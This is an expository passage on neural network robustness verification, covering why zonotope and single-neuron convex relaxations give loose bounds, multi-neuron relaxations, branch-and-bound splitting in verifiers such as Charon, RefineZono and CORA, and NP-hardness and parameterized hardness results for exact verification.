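The two-neuron example shows the first two losses separately. Its output is y = x₁ + M, where M is the combined error of the two ReLUs. The true range of y is [0, 2], but DeepZ gives [-1, 3]. A verifier that kept M within its true range [0, 1] but ignored how M depends on x₁ would get [-1, 2]. Ignoring that dependence therefore lowers the lower bound by 1, and treating the two errors as independent raises the upper bound by 1. Order reduction would add no looseness here, because y is a single number.

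### Loose bounds make more neurons unstable

The verifier computes each neuron's bounds l and u from a set that is already too large, so looseness in one layer causes more in the next. Suppose we extend the two-neuron network with two more neurons, ReLU(y + 0.5) and ReLU(2.5 - y), and add their outputs. The true range of y is [0, 2], so both inputs are at least 0.5, both ReLUs are stable, and the sum is always 3.

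The zonotope puts y in [-1, 3]. Both neurons then appear to range over [-0.5, 3.5], so the verifier treats them as unstable and gives each a slope of 0.875 and a new error of ±0.22. When the network adds them, the terms in y cancel but the new errors remain, and the verifier computes a range of [2.625, 3.5] for a sum that is always 3. With the correct bounds on y, it would have treated both neurons as stable, and therefore linear, and computed exactly 3.

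If a neuron is already unstable, wider bounds enlarge its error in proportion: doubling l and u doubles μ.

This feedback should make an enclosure grow faster than the perturbation. Fingerhut and colleagues measured such an effect on eight-layer networks trained to reproduce a wavy function of one variable. When they increased the perturbation radius by two orders of magnitude, the ratio of the zonotope's size to the radius rose twelvefold. The function itself can't account for this rise, because its true range grows, on average, no faster than the radius. Its range over a long interval is at most the sum of its ranges over the short intervals that make it up.

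### A back-of-envelope calculation for wide layers

A neuron with bounds [-a, a] adds an error of ±a/4, by DeepZ's formula. Suppose n such neurons feed into one neuron of the next layer, with weights of 1/√n or -1/√n. Weights of roughly this size are common at the start of training because they keep signals from growing or fading as they pass through the layers. The zonotope bound adds up absolute values, so the worst-case error is

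n × (1/√n) × a/4 = √n · a/4.

Suppose instead that the n errors are independent and uniformly distributed between -a/4 and a/4. Their weighted sum then has a standard deviation of a/(4√3), or about 0.14a, for any n.

| Unstable neurons n | Worst-case error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | a | 0.14a |
| 256 | 4a | 0.14a |
| 1,024 | 8a | 0.14a |
| 4,096 | 16a | 0.14a |

Depth compounds this. If every neuron in the next layer is also unstable, with bounds of about ±√n · a/4, its error is √n/4 times as large as before. With 256 neurons per layer the errors grow fourfold at every layer, and after five layers they are about 1,000 times as large. (This ignores shifts of the centre, which are small by comparison, and the older generators, which would widen the bounds further.)

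The zonotope's upper bound may not be reachable. A neuron's error is largest when its input is at either end of [-a, a] and smallest when its input is 0. To reach the bound, a single image would have to put the input of every neuron with a positive weight at an end of its range and the input of every neuron with a negative weight at 0. This is usually impossible when there are more neurons than inputs. An adversary can still cause a much larger error than a random input would, so a small typical error doesn't show that the network is safe.

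The worst-case error of 8a assumes that all 1,024 neurons are unstable. If only 50 are, it falls to about 0.4a. Most neurons may be stable under a small perturbation, but a somewhat larger one can make the same network impossible to certify. Some training methods keep neurons stable for this reason.

### One pass and many passes

In a single pass through a narrow network, the looseness can be modest. Fingerhut and colleagues compared enclosures with sampled outputs for networks trained on the wavy function, with inputs varying by ±0.05. The zonotope was 8% too wide for two-layer networks, 16% for four and 44% for eight. CROWN was 26% too wide at eight layers. α-CROWN, which optimizes its slopes, stayed within 0.4% at every depth, but at eight layers it took about 80 times as long as CROWN. Each of these networks was the difference of two monotone networks. For conventional networks trained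 on the same function, the zonotope's excess width rose from 8% to 38%.

The effect of perturbing more inputs is harder to judge from their results. With a radius of 0.5, the zonotope was 1.65 times too large for 2 inputs, 1.77 times for 20 and 360 times for 100. But at least one of the networks behind the last figure fitted its data poorly (its R² was below 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit), and the researchers say they don't use such cases to compare verification methods. When only two of the 100 inputs varied, the zonotope was 2.6 times too large, so most of the increase comes from the size of the input set.

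Zonotope enclosures loosen much more when a network runs in a loop than in one forward pass. Fingerhut and colleagues trained small networks to predict the fill levels of two connected tanks four seconds ahead, at a constant inflow. They enclosed the levels after each step in a zonotope and used it as the input set for the next, for up to 40 steps. Eleven steps through an eight-layer network take the set through 88 layers.

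The experiment used three trained networks at each depth and 20 input sets per network, for 60 runs per depth. Each input set had a radius of 0.2 in standardized units. The size of a set was the sum of the side lengths of the smallest box around it. Each run compared the enclosures with 2,000 simulated trajectories.

With three layers, every enclosure stayed finite. Its size rose from 1.3 to 4.3 times that of the sampled set within 33 steps, with a peak of 6.9. With eight layers, the median size passed one million after 11 steps and reached 2.9 × 10³⁷ after 30. The computation failed in 26 of the 60 runs, after the size had passed 8 × 10³⁷ or was no longer finite. Meanwhile, the sampled set shrank by a factor of more than 10,000.

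The enclosure grew past a size of 1,000 in 41 of the 60 eight-layer runs and stayed below 10 in the other 19. Feedback between bounds and errors would produce such a split. While the enclosure is small, few neurons are unstable and the network's contraction shrinks the set. Above some size, each step adds more error than the contraction removes. But the runs used only three networks, so the split may also reflect which network each run used.

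Order reduction could have caused the explosion, since the verifier cut the zonotope to order 20 after every step with Girard's method. Fingerhut and colleagues therefore repeated the test with orders from 10 to 200, on the tanks and on a swinging pendulum. Raising the order from 20 to 200 made the enclosure about ten times smaller after 20 steps, though going from 100 to 200 changed little. But the median step at which the enclosure first became 100 times larger than the sampled set stayed the same for both systems. Order reduction made the explosion somewhat bigger but didn't cause it, so the likely cause is the errors added at the activation functions.

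The experiment was meant to demonstrate the advantages of the difference-of-monotone architecture, whose bounds need only two ordinary forward passes and stayed close to the sampled set. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison changes both the network and the verification method.

### The convex relaxation barrier

If the errors at individual neurons cause the looseness, a tighter shape for each neuron might remove it. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) measured how much this can help in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*.

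The tightest convex enclosure of a single ReLU is Ehlers's triangle, so the best verifier that relaxes each neuron separately puts a triangle at every unstable neuron. It computes the tightest bounds l and u that the triangles in earlier layers allow, then solves a linear program for each output margin. DeepZ, CROWN and DeepPoly can't give tighter results, because their shapes all contain the triangle. Salman and colleagues found that methods that apply Lagrange multipliers to the original network, without relaxing its ReLUs first, have exactly the same limit, although they had seemed potentially stronger.

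Testing this ideal verifier took a lot of computation because every hidden neuron needs its own linear programs. The experiments ran around 100 million jobs on a cluster of 1,000 machines and used more than 22 years of processor time. The researchers compared the verifier with a fast method by Wong and Kolter that avoids linear programs, a standard attack, and an exact solver with a one-hour limit.

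The table gives some of their results on handwritten digits, for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The "shown to fail" column is the share of test images that the network misclassifies or for which the attack or the exact solver found an adversarial example. The other columns give the share that each method could not certify.

| Training | ε | Shown to fail | Exact solver, one hour | Best single-neuron relaxation | Fast method |
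|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4% | 48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 16.3% | 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| For certification | 0.1 | 14.5% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

For the network trained on adversarial examples, the ideal relaxation improved on the fast method by about 10 percentage points. The exact solver certified another 27% of the test images, which no method that relaxes neurons one at a time can certify. The true gap may be larger, because the solver ran out of time on many of the remaining images. For the network trained with certification in mind, the ideal relaxation came within 3 points of the exact answer, so relaxing neurons one at a time loses much less there.

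In another experiment, Salman and colleagues searched for the largest ε that each method could certify and compared it with the smallest ε at which the attack succeeded. For the ideal relaxation, the median shortfall grew with both width and depth. On ordinarily trained convolutional networks for MNIST, it rose from 53% to 69% as the layers became eight times as wide. On fully connected networks with 100 neurons per layer, it rose from 46% with two hidden layers to 57% with nine. When the same two architectures were trained on adversarial examples, the shortfalls were 33% and 64%. Each figure is based on only ten images and can overstate the relaxation's looseness, because the attack may have missed the smallest adversarial perturbation.

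Salman and colleagues trace the looseness partly to the recursion, in which loose early bounds loosen later ones, and partly to unstable neurons. They note that looseness also arises because each layer's relaxation starts from separate bounds on its neurons, which form a box, even when the neurons' inputs are strongly related. Semidefinite relaxations avoid this limitation because they can represent interactions between neurons in a layer, but they are tighter in some cases and looser in others.

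### What a relaxation can bound exactly

A verifier can bound one network much more tightly than another that computes the same function. For example, 1 - ReLU(x) + ReLU(x - 1) and ReLU(1 - ReLU(x)) both equal 1 for x ≤ 0, fall linearly to 0 at x = 1 and stay at 0. For x in [0, 2], interval arithmetic gives [-1, 2] for the sum and the exact range, [0, 1], for the nested formula, because the outer ReLU cuts off the negative part of [-1, 1].

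Perhaps overcoming this barrier only requires finding the right network. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that for any continuous function f on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds are within δ of the true range of f on every box in the region. So for any robust network that is hard to certify, another network computes almost the same outputs, and interval bounds can certify it almost as well as a complete verifier could certify the original.

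The proof cuts f into horizontal slices of height at most δ/2 and builds a subnetwork for each one. Clipping keeps the interval bounds of every subnetwork between 0 and 1, so the error from one slice cannot exceed its height. For a given input box, most slices lie clearly below or above the range of f, and interval arithmetic computes these exactly. Only four slices can add error, two at each end of the range.

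The theorem has little practical use because the subnetworks consist of small bumps placed on a fine grid. With just ten grid points per axis, a 784-pixel image would need a grid of 10^784 points. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, 2020) extends the theorem to other activation functions, but concludes that such networks cannot be constructed efficiently with any abstract domain.

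Exact certification with intervals is impossible even in very simple cases. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) showed in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that, for a dataset of three points on a line, every ReLU network that classifies the points has some true robustness property around them that interval analysis cannot prove. This is compatible with the existence theorem, which applies when the regions around the points stay a fixed distance apart. Intervals can then certify all the regions for some network, but no single network works for every region up to the boundary where the classes meet.

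The limit is tighter for networks with one hidden layer. Mirman and colleagues place points at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating labels, and require robustness within a radius α of each. Interval analysis cannot certify any one-hidden-layer network on ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more such points (9 for α = 0.5 and 25 for α = 0.1), although some networks of this kind are robust on them. The network's slope at any x is a sum over the active neurons in which positive and negative terms cancel, but the width of the interval bound depends on the sum of their absolute values. Each change in the output's direction needs more neurons, and a ReLU that has switched on stays on all the way to one end of the line. The absolute values therefore accumulate towards at least one end, where the bound becomes too wide.

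Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, asked which functions some ReLU network can compute in such a way that a given relaxation is exact on every input box. They considered functions made of finitely many linear pieces. With one input, intervals can be exact for every function that only rises or only falls, but not for |x|. DeepPoly's lines and the triangle relaxation can also be exact for every convex function, including |x|. (If a network computes |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x), DeepZ is exact on [-1, 1], but on [-1, 3] it gives [-½, 3] instead of [0, 3].)

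The triangle relaxation gives loose bounds even for the maximum of two numbers. The obvious network for computing it is y + ReLU(x - y). When x and y both lie in [0, 1], the triangle allows an output of 1.5 at x = y = 1, where the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues proved that no other finite ReLU network avoids this problem on every box. They consider a region around a point where x = y, small enough that each ReLU either never switches or switches exactly on that line. There, they can collapse the network into a single-layer one without loosening its bounds. The collapsed network has to be y + ReLU(x - y), apart from a change of scale and position, so it has the same flaw. The relaxation fails even though finding the exact range of a maximum only requires evaluating it at two corners of the box. The problem also affects max pooling, which verifiers often build from this formula.

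### Relaxing several neurons together

Since the barrier comes from treating neurons separately, some verifiers relax small groups of them jointly. Singh and colleagues introduced this approach in 2019 with their verifier kPoly. Its k-ReLU relaxation encloses the inputs and outputs of up to k unstable neurons in one convex set. PRIMA, which Müller and colleagues published in 2022, approximates these joint sets instead of computing them exactly, to handle larger networks.

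The two-neuron example shows the benefit. Separate triangles give v₁ + v₂ ≤ x₁ + 2, where v₁ and v₂ are the two ReLU outputs, and hence an upper bound of 3. But the inputs z₁ and z₂ lie in a diamond. At its four corners v₁ + v₂ equals x₁ + 1, and everywhere else it is at most x₁ + 1. The smallest convex set around both neurons' inputs and outputs therefore satisfies

v₁ + v₂ ≤ x₁ + 1,

which gives the exact range [0, 2].

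The improvement depends entirely on restricting z₁ and z₂ to a diamond. If the verifier used only the box [-2, 2]² for them, the smallest joint convex set would be the two separate triangles again. Salman and colleagues prove the same result for whole layers of ReLUs. A multi-neuron verifier therefore needs some record of how a layer's inputs vary together, which a zonotope provides.

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, show that a small change makes the bound on the maximum of two numbers exact. In y + ReLU(x - y), only one neuron is unstable, so k-ReLU, which groups only unstable neurons, still gives an upper bound of 1.5. If the relaxation also includes the stable neuron that carries y, it bounds the unstable neuron's output by 1 - y. The sum is then at most 1, which is exact. Repeating this step gives exact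 bounds for the maximum of any number of inputs in [0, 1].

They also proved that joint relaxations have a barrier of their own. Suppose a verifier could compute the smallest convex set around an entire layer's inputs and outputs, however many neurons it has. It would still fail on the following network, whose inputs x₁ and x₂ range over [-1, 1]:

u₁ = ReLU(-x₁ - 1.5x₂ - 0.5), u₂ = ReLU(-x₁ + 1.5x₂ - 0.5).

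The possible pairs (u₁, u₂) form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two spikes along the axes that end at (2, 0) and (0, 2). The next layers compute |u₁ - 1| + |u₂ - 1|, which is at least 1 on this set. But any convex set that contains the tips of both spikes also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where the output is 0. Later layers can't remove that point, because each relaxation covers only one layer. Multiplying the output by a large constant makes the error arbitrarily large.

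Relaxing several layers together doesn't remove the barrier either, unless the relaxation covers the whole network. Mao and colleagues consider a verifier that computes the smallest convex set for any fixed fraction of the layers, such as 99% of them. They make it fail by inserting enough layers that return their input unchanged between the two halves of a network like the one above. No joint relaxation then spans both halves, so the relaxed set still contains the point (1, 1). The result also holds for sigmoid and tanh networks, and they checked their proofs in the proof language Lean.

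They also prove that for any network and any given input set, there is an equivalent network on which the full-layer relaxation is exact. The construction adds layers that clip the output to its true range, so it requires knowing that range beforehand. Clipping makes interval arithmetic exact too. If the true range is [0, 1] and the original output is v, interval arithmetic gives exactly [0, 1] for 1 - ReLU(1 - ReLU(v)), using any bounds on v that contain the true range, however loose. The maximum function is better evidence for joint relaxations, because their bounds on it are exact without clipping.

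Mao and colleagues' result on splitting may matter more in practice. A verifier can divide a query into cases according to whether an unstable neuron's input is positive or negative, and bound each case separately. With a single-neuron relaxation, it may have to keep splitting until no unstable neurons are left. A full-layer relaxation is exact once the set stays convex at every layer, which can happen earlier. Under these stopping rules, the full-layer relaxation provably never needs more cases than a single-neuron relaxation, and in one example it needs exponentially fewer than DeepPoly. For large networks, though, computing the full-layer relaxation even once takes a lot of computation.

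## Splitting the query, and why exact answers are expensive

When an enclosure is too loose to settle a query, the verifier can split the query into smaller cases and enclose each one separately. Branch and bound does this repeatedly. The verifier keeps a list of open cases and computes bounds for them one at a time. If the bounds prove the property for a case, it drops that case, and if it finds a counterexample, it stops. Otherwise it splits the case and puts the parts back on the list. If the list becomes empty, the property holds.

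Verifiers commonly split a query either by cutting the input region, for example by halving the range of one pixel, or by dividing an unstable neuron into the cases z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0. The neuron's ReLU is linear in each case, so it adds no error.

### Finishing the two-neuron example

Splitting both neurons of the running example gives four cases.

| z₁ | z₂ | Inputs | y | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
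| ≥ 0 | ≥ 0 | x₁ ≥ \|x₂\| | 2x₁ | [0, 2] |
| ≥ 0 | ≤ 0 | x₂ ≥ \|x₁\| | x₁ + x₂ | [0, 2] |
| ≤ 0 | ≥ 0 | -x₂ ≥ \|x₁\| | x₁ - x₂ | [0, 2] |
| ≤ 0 | ≤ 0 | -x₁ ≥ \|x₂\| | 0 | 0 |

Together they give the true range, [0, 2]. The inputs of each case form a triangle, which isn't a zonotope. If the verifier applied the zonotope formula to the whole input square, it would get [-2, 2] for the case y = 2x₁. To get the lower bound right, it has to keep the inequalities z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0, which add up to 2x₁ ≥ 0. Constrained zonotopes can store such inequalities. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, builds them into its backward bounds, according to Ladner and colleagues.

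Proving one particular property can take fewer cases. The zonotope failed earlier to prove that y stays below 2.5, so the verifier first splits z₁. If z₁ ≤ 0, only the other ReLU is left and the zonotope's upper bound on y is 2. If z₁ ≥ 0, the upper bound is still 3, so the verifier splits z₂ as well and gets an upper bound of 2 in both parts. The proof takes three final cases and five enclosures, counting the two that failed.

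Splitting the inputs takes longer here. Suppose the verifier always halves the longest side of a box, starting with x₁. The half with x₁ ≤ 0 has an upper bound of 1.33. The other half has an upper bound of 2.67, and cutting it at x₂ = 0 gives 2.5 for each part, which is still slightly too high. Halving each part again brings all the bounds down to 2.33 or less. The verifier ends up with five boxes, after computing nine enclosures.

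Input splitting also never reaches the exact maximum. The line z₂ = 0 runs through the corner (1, 1), so the second neuron stays unstable on any square with that corner. The upper bound on such a square with side s ≤ 1 is 2 + s/2, so proving y < 2.01 would require a square there with sides shorter than 0.02. Neuron splitting is exact after finitely many steps because it cuts along the lines where the ReLUs bend.

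### Five inputs or 784

Input splitting works well when there are few inputs, as in the ACAS Xu networks, which have five each. Halving every input's range once gives 32 boxes, and cutting every range into 16 parts gives about a million, which a GPU can process in batches. For a 784-pixel image, halving every pixel's range once gives 2^784, or about 10^236, boxes. Halving only one pixel's range barely helps. If a neuron adds up all the pixels with weight 1, its range narrows from 1,568ε to 1,567ε.

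The number of neuron splits doesn't depend directly on the number of pixels, but each split can double the number of cases, so 30 unstable neurons can give about a billion. In practice the verifier may have to check fewer, because it may settle a case long before splitting every neuron, some sign combinations are impossible, and fixing one neuron's sign may make others stable.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extends the simplex method for linear programs and puts off splitting for as long as it can. It keeps a tentative value for every neuron, lets some values violate a bound or a ReLU constraint, and repairs the violations one at a time. It only occasionally has to guess a neuron's sign, and it backtracks if the guess fails. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) treats this as a form of branch and bound, with one new problem for each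 sign. On ACAS Xu, Katz and colleagues found that the search could ignore many ReLUs, which made the search space at least ten times smaller.

### Several zonotopes at once, and a search for counterexamples

A set-based verifier can also split sets inside the network. One version of AI2 tracks a limited number of zonotopes. When a ReLU bends a set, the verifier cuts the set at z = 0 and propagates the two parts separately. The L-shaped set from an earlier section then becomes two line segments.

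Choosing how many zonotopes to keep is difficult. *Optimization and Abstraction* (Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues, 2019) uses a learned policy to make this choice. Its verifier, Charon, first searches for a counterexample by gradient descent on the correct class's margin over its closest rival. If the lowest margin it finds is positive, Charon attempts a proof, and the policy chooses whether to use intervals or zonotopes and how many sets to keep. If the proof fails, the policy chooses an input coordinate and where to split it, and Charon starts again on both parts.

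The policy uses four features, including the lowest margin found and the average side length of the region. Anderson and colleagues trained it on only 12 ACAS Xu properties, then applied it to image classifiers.

Gradient descent can miss a counterexample however small the region is, so this procedure might never stop. To guarantee termination, Charon also stops when it finds a point with a margin of at most δ, a small positive number. Every cut shrinks the region's diameter by at least a fixed factor, and the diameter of the output enclosure is at most a constant times that of the region. Once the enclosure is small enough, a margin above δ at one point implies a positive margin everywhere in the region. As a result of the new stopping rule, a reported counterexample may be a correctly classified input with a margin of at most δ. Anderson and colleagues call this δ-completeness.

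They tested Charon on 602 problems and seven networks: six fully connected ones, with three to nine layers of 100 or 200 neurons, and one convolutional one. The networks classified MNIST digits or the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. The problems used the brightening perturbations from the first section, which have a brightness threshold instead of a fixed ε. Pixels below the threshold couldn't change, so there were fewer dimensions to split. Each problem had a limit of 1,000 seconds of processor time.

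Charon solved 84.7% more problems than AI2 with one zonotope and 59.7% more than AI2 with up to 64. On the problems that both tools could solve, Charon was 1.12 times as fast as the one-zonotope version and 6.15 times as fast as the 64-zonotope version. Anderson and colleagues had to reimplement AI2 for the comparison. The 64-zonotope version timed out on every problem for the convolutional network, so using more zonotopes isn't always worth the extra computation.

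Part of Charon's lead comes from finding counterexamples, which AI2 doesn't look for. On the 585 problems with fully connected networks, Charon found 123 counterexamples, Reluplex found one, and ReluVal, which splits inputs by a fixed rule, found none. Charon was also better at proving robustness. Of the problems where Charon proved it, ReluVal solved only 35–70%.

### RefineZono: integer programming for the hidden bounds

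Splitting can also improve the bounds on individual hidden neurons while the verifier still passes a single zonotope through the network. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) do this in *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks* with a verifier called RefineZono. It describes the first few layers exactly as a mixed-integer linear program, with a 0-or-1 variable for the sign of each unstable neuron. A solver then minimizes and maximizes a neuron's input z, splitting cases internally. RefineZono uses only the resulting bounds l and u to compute a smaller DeepZ parallelogram, then continues with the zonotope.

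In the previous section, the zonotope's loose range for y made the neurons ReLU(y + 0.5) and ReLU(2.5 - y) look unstable, which hid that their sum is always 3. An integer program with two binary variables finds the true range of y, [0, 2]. With that range, both later neurons are stable, and the zonotope gives exactly 3.

Integer programs take longer to solve with every layer, so RefineZono switches to linear programs with Ehlers's triangles in deeper layers, and may use the plain zonotope after that. It also limits the solver's time, often to a second per neuron, which is sound because the solver has a valid bound whenever it stops. It refines neurons with wide ranges and large outgoing weights first.

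The table gives results for some of the networks when every pixel can change by up to ε. The percentages are of the images classified correctly among the first 100 in each test set, and the times are averages per image. A name such as 6×100 means 6 layers of 100 neurons each. DiffAI, mentioned earlier, is a training system that makes networks easier to certify.

| Network | Neurons | DiffAI training | ε | DeepZ | DeepPoly | RefineZono |
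|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6×100 | 610 | No | 0.02 | 31%, 0.6 s | 47%, 0.2 s | 67%, 194 s |
| MNIST 9×200 | 1,810 | No | 0.015 | 12%, 3.7 s | 30%, 0.9 s | 38%, 826 s |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 3,604 | No | 0.12 | 7%, 1.4 s | 13%, 6 s | 21%, 748 s |
| MNIST ConvBig | 34,688 | Yes | 0.2 | 79%, 7 s | 78%, 61 s | 80%, 193 s |
| MNIST ConvSuper | 88,500 | Yes | 0.1 | 97%, 133 s | 97%, 400 s | 97%, 665 s |
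| CIFAR-10 6×100 | 610 | No | 0.0012 | 31%, 4 s | 46%, 0.6 s | 46%, 765 s |

RefineZono certified more images than DeepPoly on six of the ten networks in the full test, but took hundreds of times as long on some of them. Network size explains little of the running time. ConvBig has almost ten times as many neurons as ConvSmall and was tested with a larger ε, yet RefineZono took about a quarter as long on it. Singh and colleagues attribute this to how ConvBig was trained, which leaves few neurons that need refinement. Their ranking of the neurons seems to matter less. When they reversed it on the 9×200 network, RefineZono took about the same time and certified only two fewer images.

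RefineZono can also be complete on small networks, by giving the whole query to the integer-programming solver whenever DeepZ fails. For an MNIST network with 160 neurons and ε = 0.03, it proved 85% of the images robust, in 28 seconds on average. The same solver took 123 seconds when it started from interval bounds and 35 seconds from linear-programming bounds. For a hard ACAS Xu property, Singh and colleagues cut the five-dimensional input region into 6,300 boxes and certified all of them in 227 seconds, over four times as fast as the best earlier verifier.

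### Cutting away inputs that are already safe

A failed zonotope check still proves that part of the input set is safe. Take the property y < 2.5 again. The zonotope for the output was

y → 1 + β₁ + ½β₃ + ½β₄,

where β₁ is the input x₁ and the other two symbols are ReLU errors. Even if both errors are as large as possible, y can only reach 2.5 if β₁ ≥ ½. So the verifier can discard all inputs with x₁ < ½.

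It then encloses the remaining box, [½, 1] × [-1, 1]. Both neurons now range over [-½, 2], which gives λ = 0.8 and μ = 0.2. The new upper bound on y is 1.6 + 0.8 = 2.4, so the property holds. This took two enclosures and no splits, compared with five enclosures for neuron splitting and nine for input splitting.

Koller, Ladner and Althoff introduced this refinement in *Out of the Shadows* and implemented it in the verifier CORA. In general, suppose the unsafe outputs are those with Ay ≤ b, and the output zonotope is c + Gβ + Hγ, where β are the input's noise symbols and γ are all the errors. Every unsafe input then satisfies

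AGβ ≤ b - Ac + |AH|1,

where |AH|1 adds up the absolute values in each row of AH. CORA shrinks the range of each β to fit these inequalities, using the shortcut described earlier for constrained zonotopes. It repeats the whole step up to eight times after each split. If the errors are large, the right-hand side may be so large that the inequalities exclude nothing, and CORA has to split again.

The table compares CORA with and without the refinement on the networks and input sets of five benchmarks from the 2024 competition. The subproblem counts and times are averages over the queries that both versions solved.

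| Benchmark | Subproblems | Time | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (5 inputs) | 1,611 → 652 | 0.7 → 0.8 s | 138 → 138 | 47 → 47 |
| Two-level lattice networks (2 inputs) | 118 → 111 | 18.7 → 36.1 s | 15 → 15 | 17 → 17 |
| Distribution-shift detectors | 65 → 6 | 0.6 → 0.2 s | 63 → 63 | 8 → 8 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,402 → 1,529 | 1.6 → 0.3 s | 298 → 311 | 575 → 652 |
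| Image classifiers | 3.5 → 1 | 4.9 → 0.1 s | 18 → 18 | 54 → 128 |

On networks with two or five inputs, plain splitting is so fast that the refinement takes more time than it saves on average, although it cut the slowest ACAS Xu query from 32.5 seconds to 15.1. It saves time on the other three benchmarks. Most of the additional queries it solves are answered with counterexamples. On the image classifiers, it raised the share of queries CORA solved from 40% to 81%, but CORA proved no more of them safe. Shrinking the input set towards the unsafe inputs evidently makes them easier to find.

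The choice of what to split matters even more than the refinement. CORA estimates how much each input range and each neuron's error contributes to the size of the output zonotope, and splits the largest contributor. It needed 620 subproblems per ACAS Xu query with this rule, compared with 8,581 with a more conventional rule based on the network's gradient at the centre of the input set.

### Why the worst case is hard

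No known method avoids exponential growth on every network. The reason is that a small ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. The 3-SAT problem asks whether true-or-false variables can be set so that every clause in a list, such as "a or b or not c", is true. Let each variable be an input x_i between 0 and 1, and write "not x_i" as 1 - x_i. Now build a network that computes

Σ min(1, sum of the clause's three terms) - Σ min(x_i, 1 - x_i),

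where the first sum runs over the clauses and the second over the variables. One hidden layer is enough, because min(1, s) = 1 - ReLU(1 - s) and min(x, 1 - x) = x - ReLU(2x - 1).

With m clauses, the output is at most m, and it equals m only if every input is exactly 0 or 1 and every clause is true. So a verifier that can always decide whether the output stays below m can also solve 3-SAT.

This makes exact verification NP-hard, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists. Katz and colleagues proved the stronger result that finding a violation is NP-complete, which means it is NP-hard and also in NP.

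### Hardness with few inputs

The puzzle above needs one input per variable, so it leaves open whether networks with few inputs are also hard to verify. In a network with d inputs and at most n neurons per layer, each neuron in the first hidden layer switches on or off along a hyperplane. These n hyperplanes cut the input space into on the order of n^d regions. Every further hidden layer can cut each region again. With ℓ layers, of which ℓ - 1 are hidden, the total is on the order of n^((ℓ-1)d). The network is linear on each region, so a verifier can list the regions and solve a small linear program for each.

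For fixed d and ℓ this takes polynomial time, but the exponent can be large. ACAS Xu networks have n = 50, d = 5 and six hidden layers, which gives 50^30, or about 10^51, regions.

A better algorithm would run in time f(d) times a fixed power of the network's size, for some function f. A problem that has such an algorithm is called fixed-parameter tractable. With d = 5 and n = 1,000, for example, 2^d·n³ is about 3 × 10^10, while n^d is 10^15.

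In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) show that such an algorithm is unlikely to exist. They study positivity, the problem of deciding whether a network with one output is positive for some input. Verifying that the output is never positive is the same problem with the answers reversed. They prove that positivity for an ℓ-layer network is W[ℓ-1]-hard in the input dimension d.

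W[1], W[2] and so on are classes of problems with a parameter k. They are based on the question of whether a logic circuit outputs "true" for some input with exactly k ones. For W[t], the circuit's depth has a fixed limit, and any path through it has at most t gates with three or more inputs. If a problem is W[t]-hard, a fixed-parameter algorithm for it would give one for every problem in W[t]. Researchers think this is impossible even for t = 1. So one hidden layer is enough to make positivity hard, and each additional layer moves it up a level.

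The proof for one hidden layer starts from a graph whose nodes have k colours. The task is to find k nodes, one of each colour, that are all connected to each other. Froese and colleagues give every node a number, chosen so that no two pairs of nodes have the same sum. The network has one input per colour, so it has only k inputs even if it has thousands of neurons. For each colour, a group of neurons produces a spike of height 1 whenever the input equals the number of a node of that colour. For each pair of colours, another group produces a spike whenever the two inputs add up to the sum for an edge. The total reaches k + k(k - 1)/2 only if the inputs pick out such a set of k nodes, and otherwise stays at least 1 lower. After subtracting a constant, the question becomes whether the network's output can be positive.

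This construction also limits how much any algorithm can improve on listing the regions. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the widely held assumption that 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. If it is true, the running time of any algorithm for positivity must have an exponent that grows at least in proportion to d when ℓ is fixed, and in proportion to ℓ when d is fixed. Froese and colleagues therefore call the listing method essentially optimal. The result doesn't rule out a smaller constant in the exponent, such as n^(d/10), which would be much faster in practice.

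Deciding positivity is NP-hard even for networks with a single input, if the number of layers can grow. Approximating a network's maximum within any constant factor is also NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an enclosure that is at most, say, 1,000 times too large.

### Checking whether one zonotope contains another

For one hidden layer, the same result applies to zonotopes themselves. Take a network without biases,

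f(w) = Σ ReLU(a_i·w) - Σ ReLU(b_j·w).

The sum Σ ReLU(a_i·w) is the support function of a zonotope A, the Minkowski sum of the segments from 0 to each a_i. The other sum is the support function of a zonotope B, built the same way from the b_j. So f(w) is positive exactly when A extends further than B in direction w. Such a direction exists exactly when A is not contained in B. Since deciding positivity remains hard without biases, deciding that one zonotope is not contained in another is W[1]-hard in the dimension. The obvious method of checking every vertex of A is essentially optimal under the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

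This hardness explains why Craft, the verifier for monDEQs, uses a quicker containment check. The final robustness check doesn't have this problem, because C_y has only one inequality per rival class.

### What this means for trained networks

These theorems are about the hardest networks of a given size, and the proofs build such networks by hand. Training doesn't usually produce weights that encode a graph problem. Listing all the regions of an ACAS Xu network could require solving 10^51 linear programs, but CORA needed only 652 subproblems on average. This is partly because a query covers only a limited input set, and a proof can cover many regions at once.

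Exact verification is often slow even for ordinary networks. In experiments by Salman and colleagues on a small, ordinarily trained network, an exact solver left 28% of the images undecided after an hour on each.

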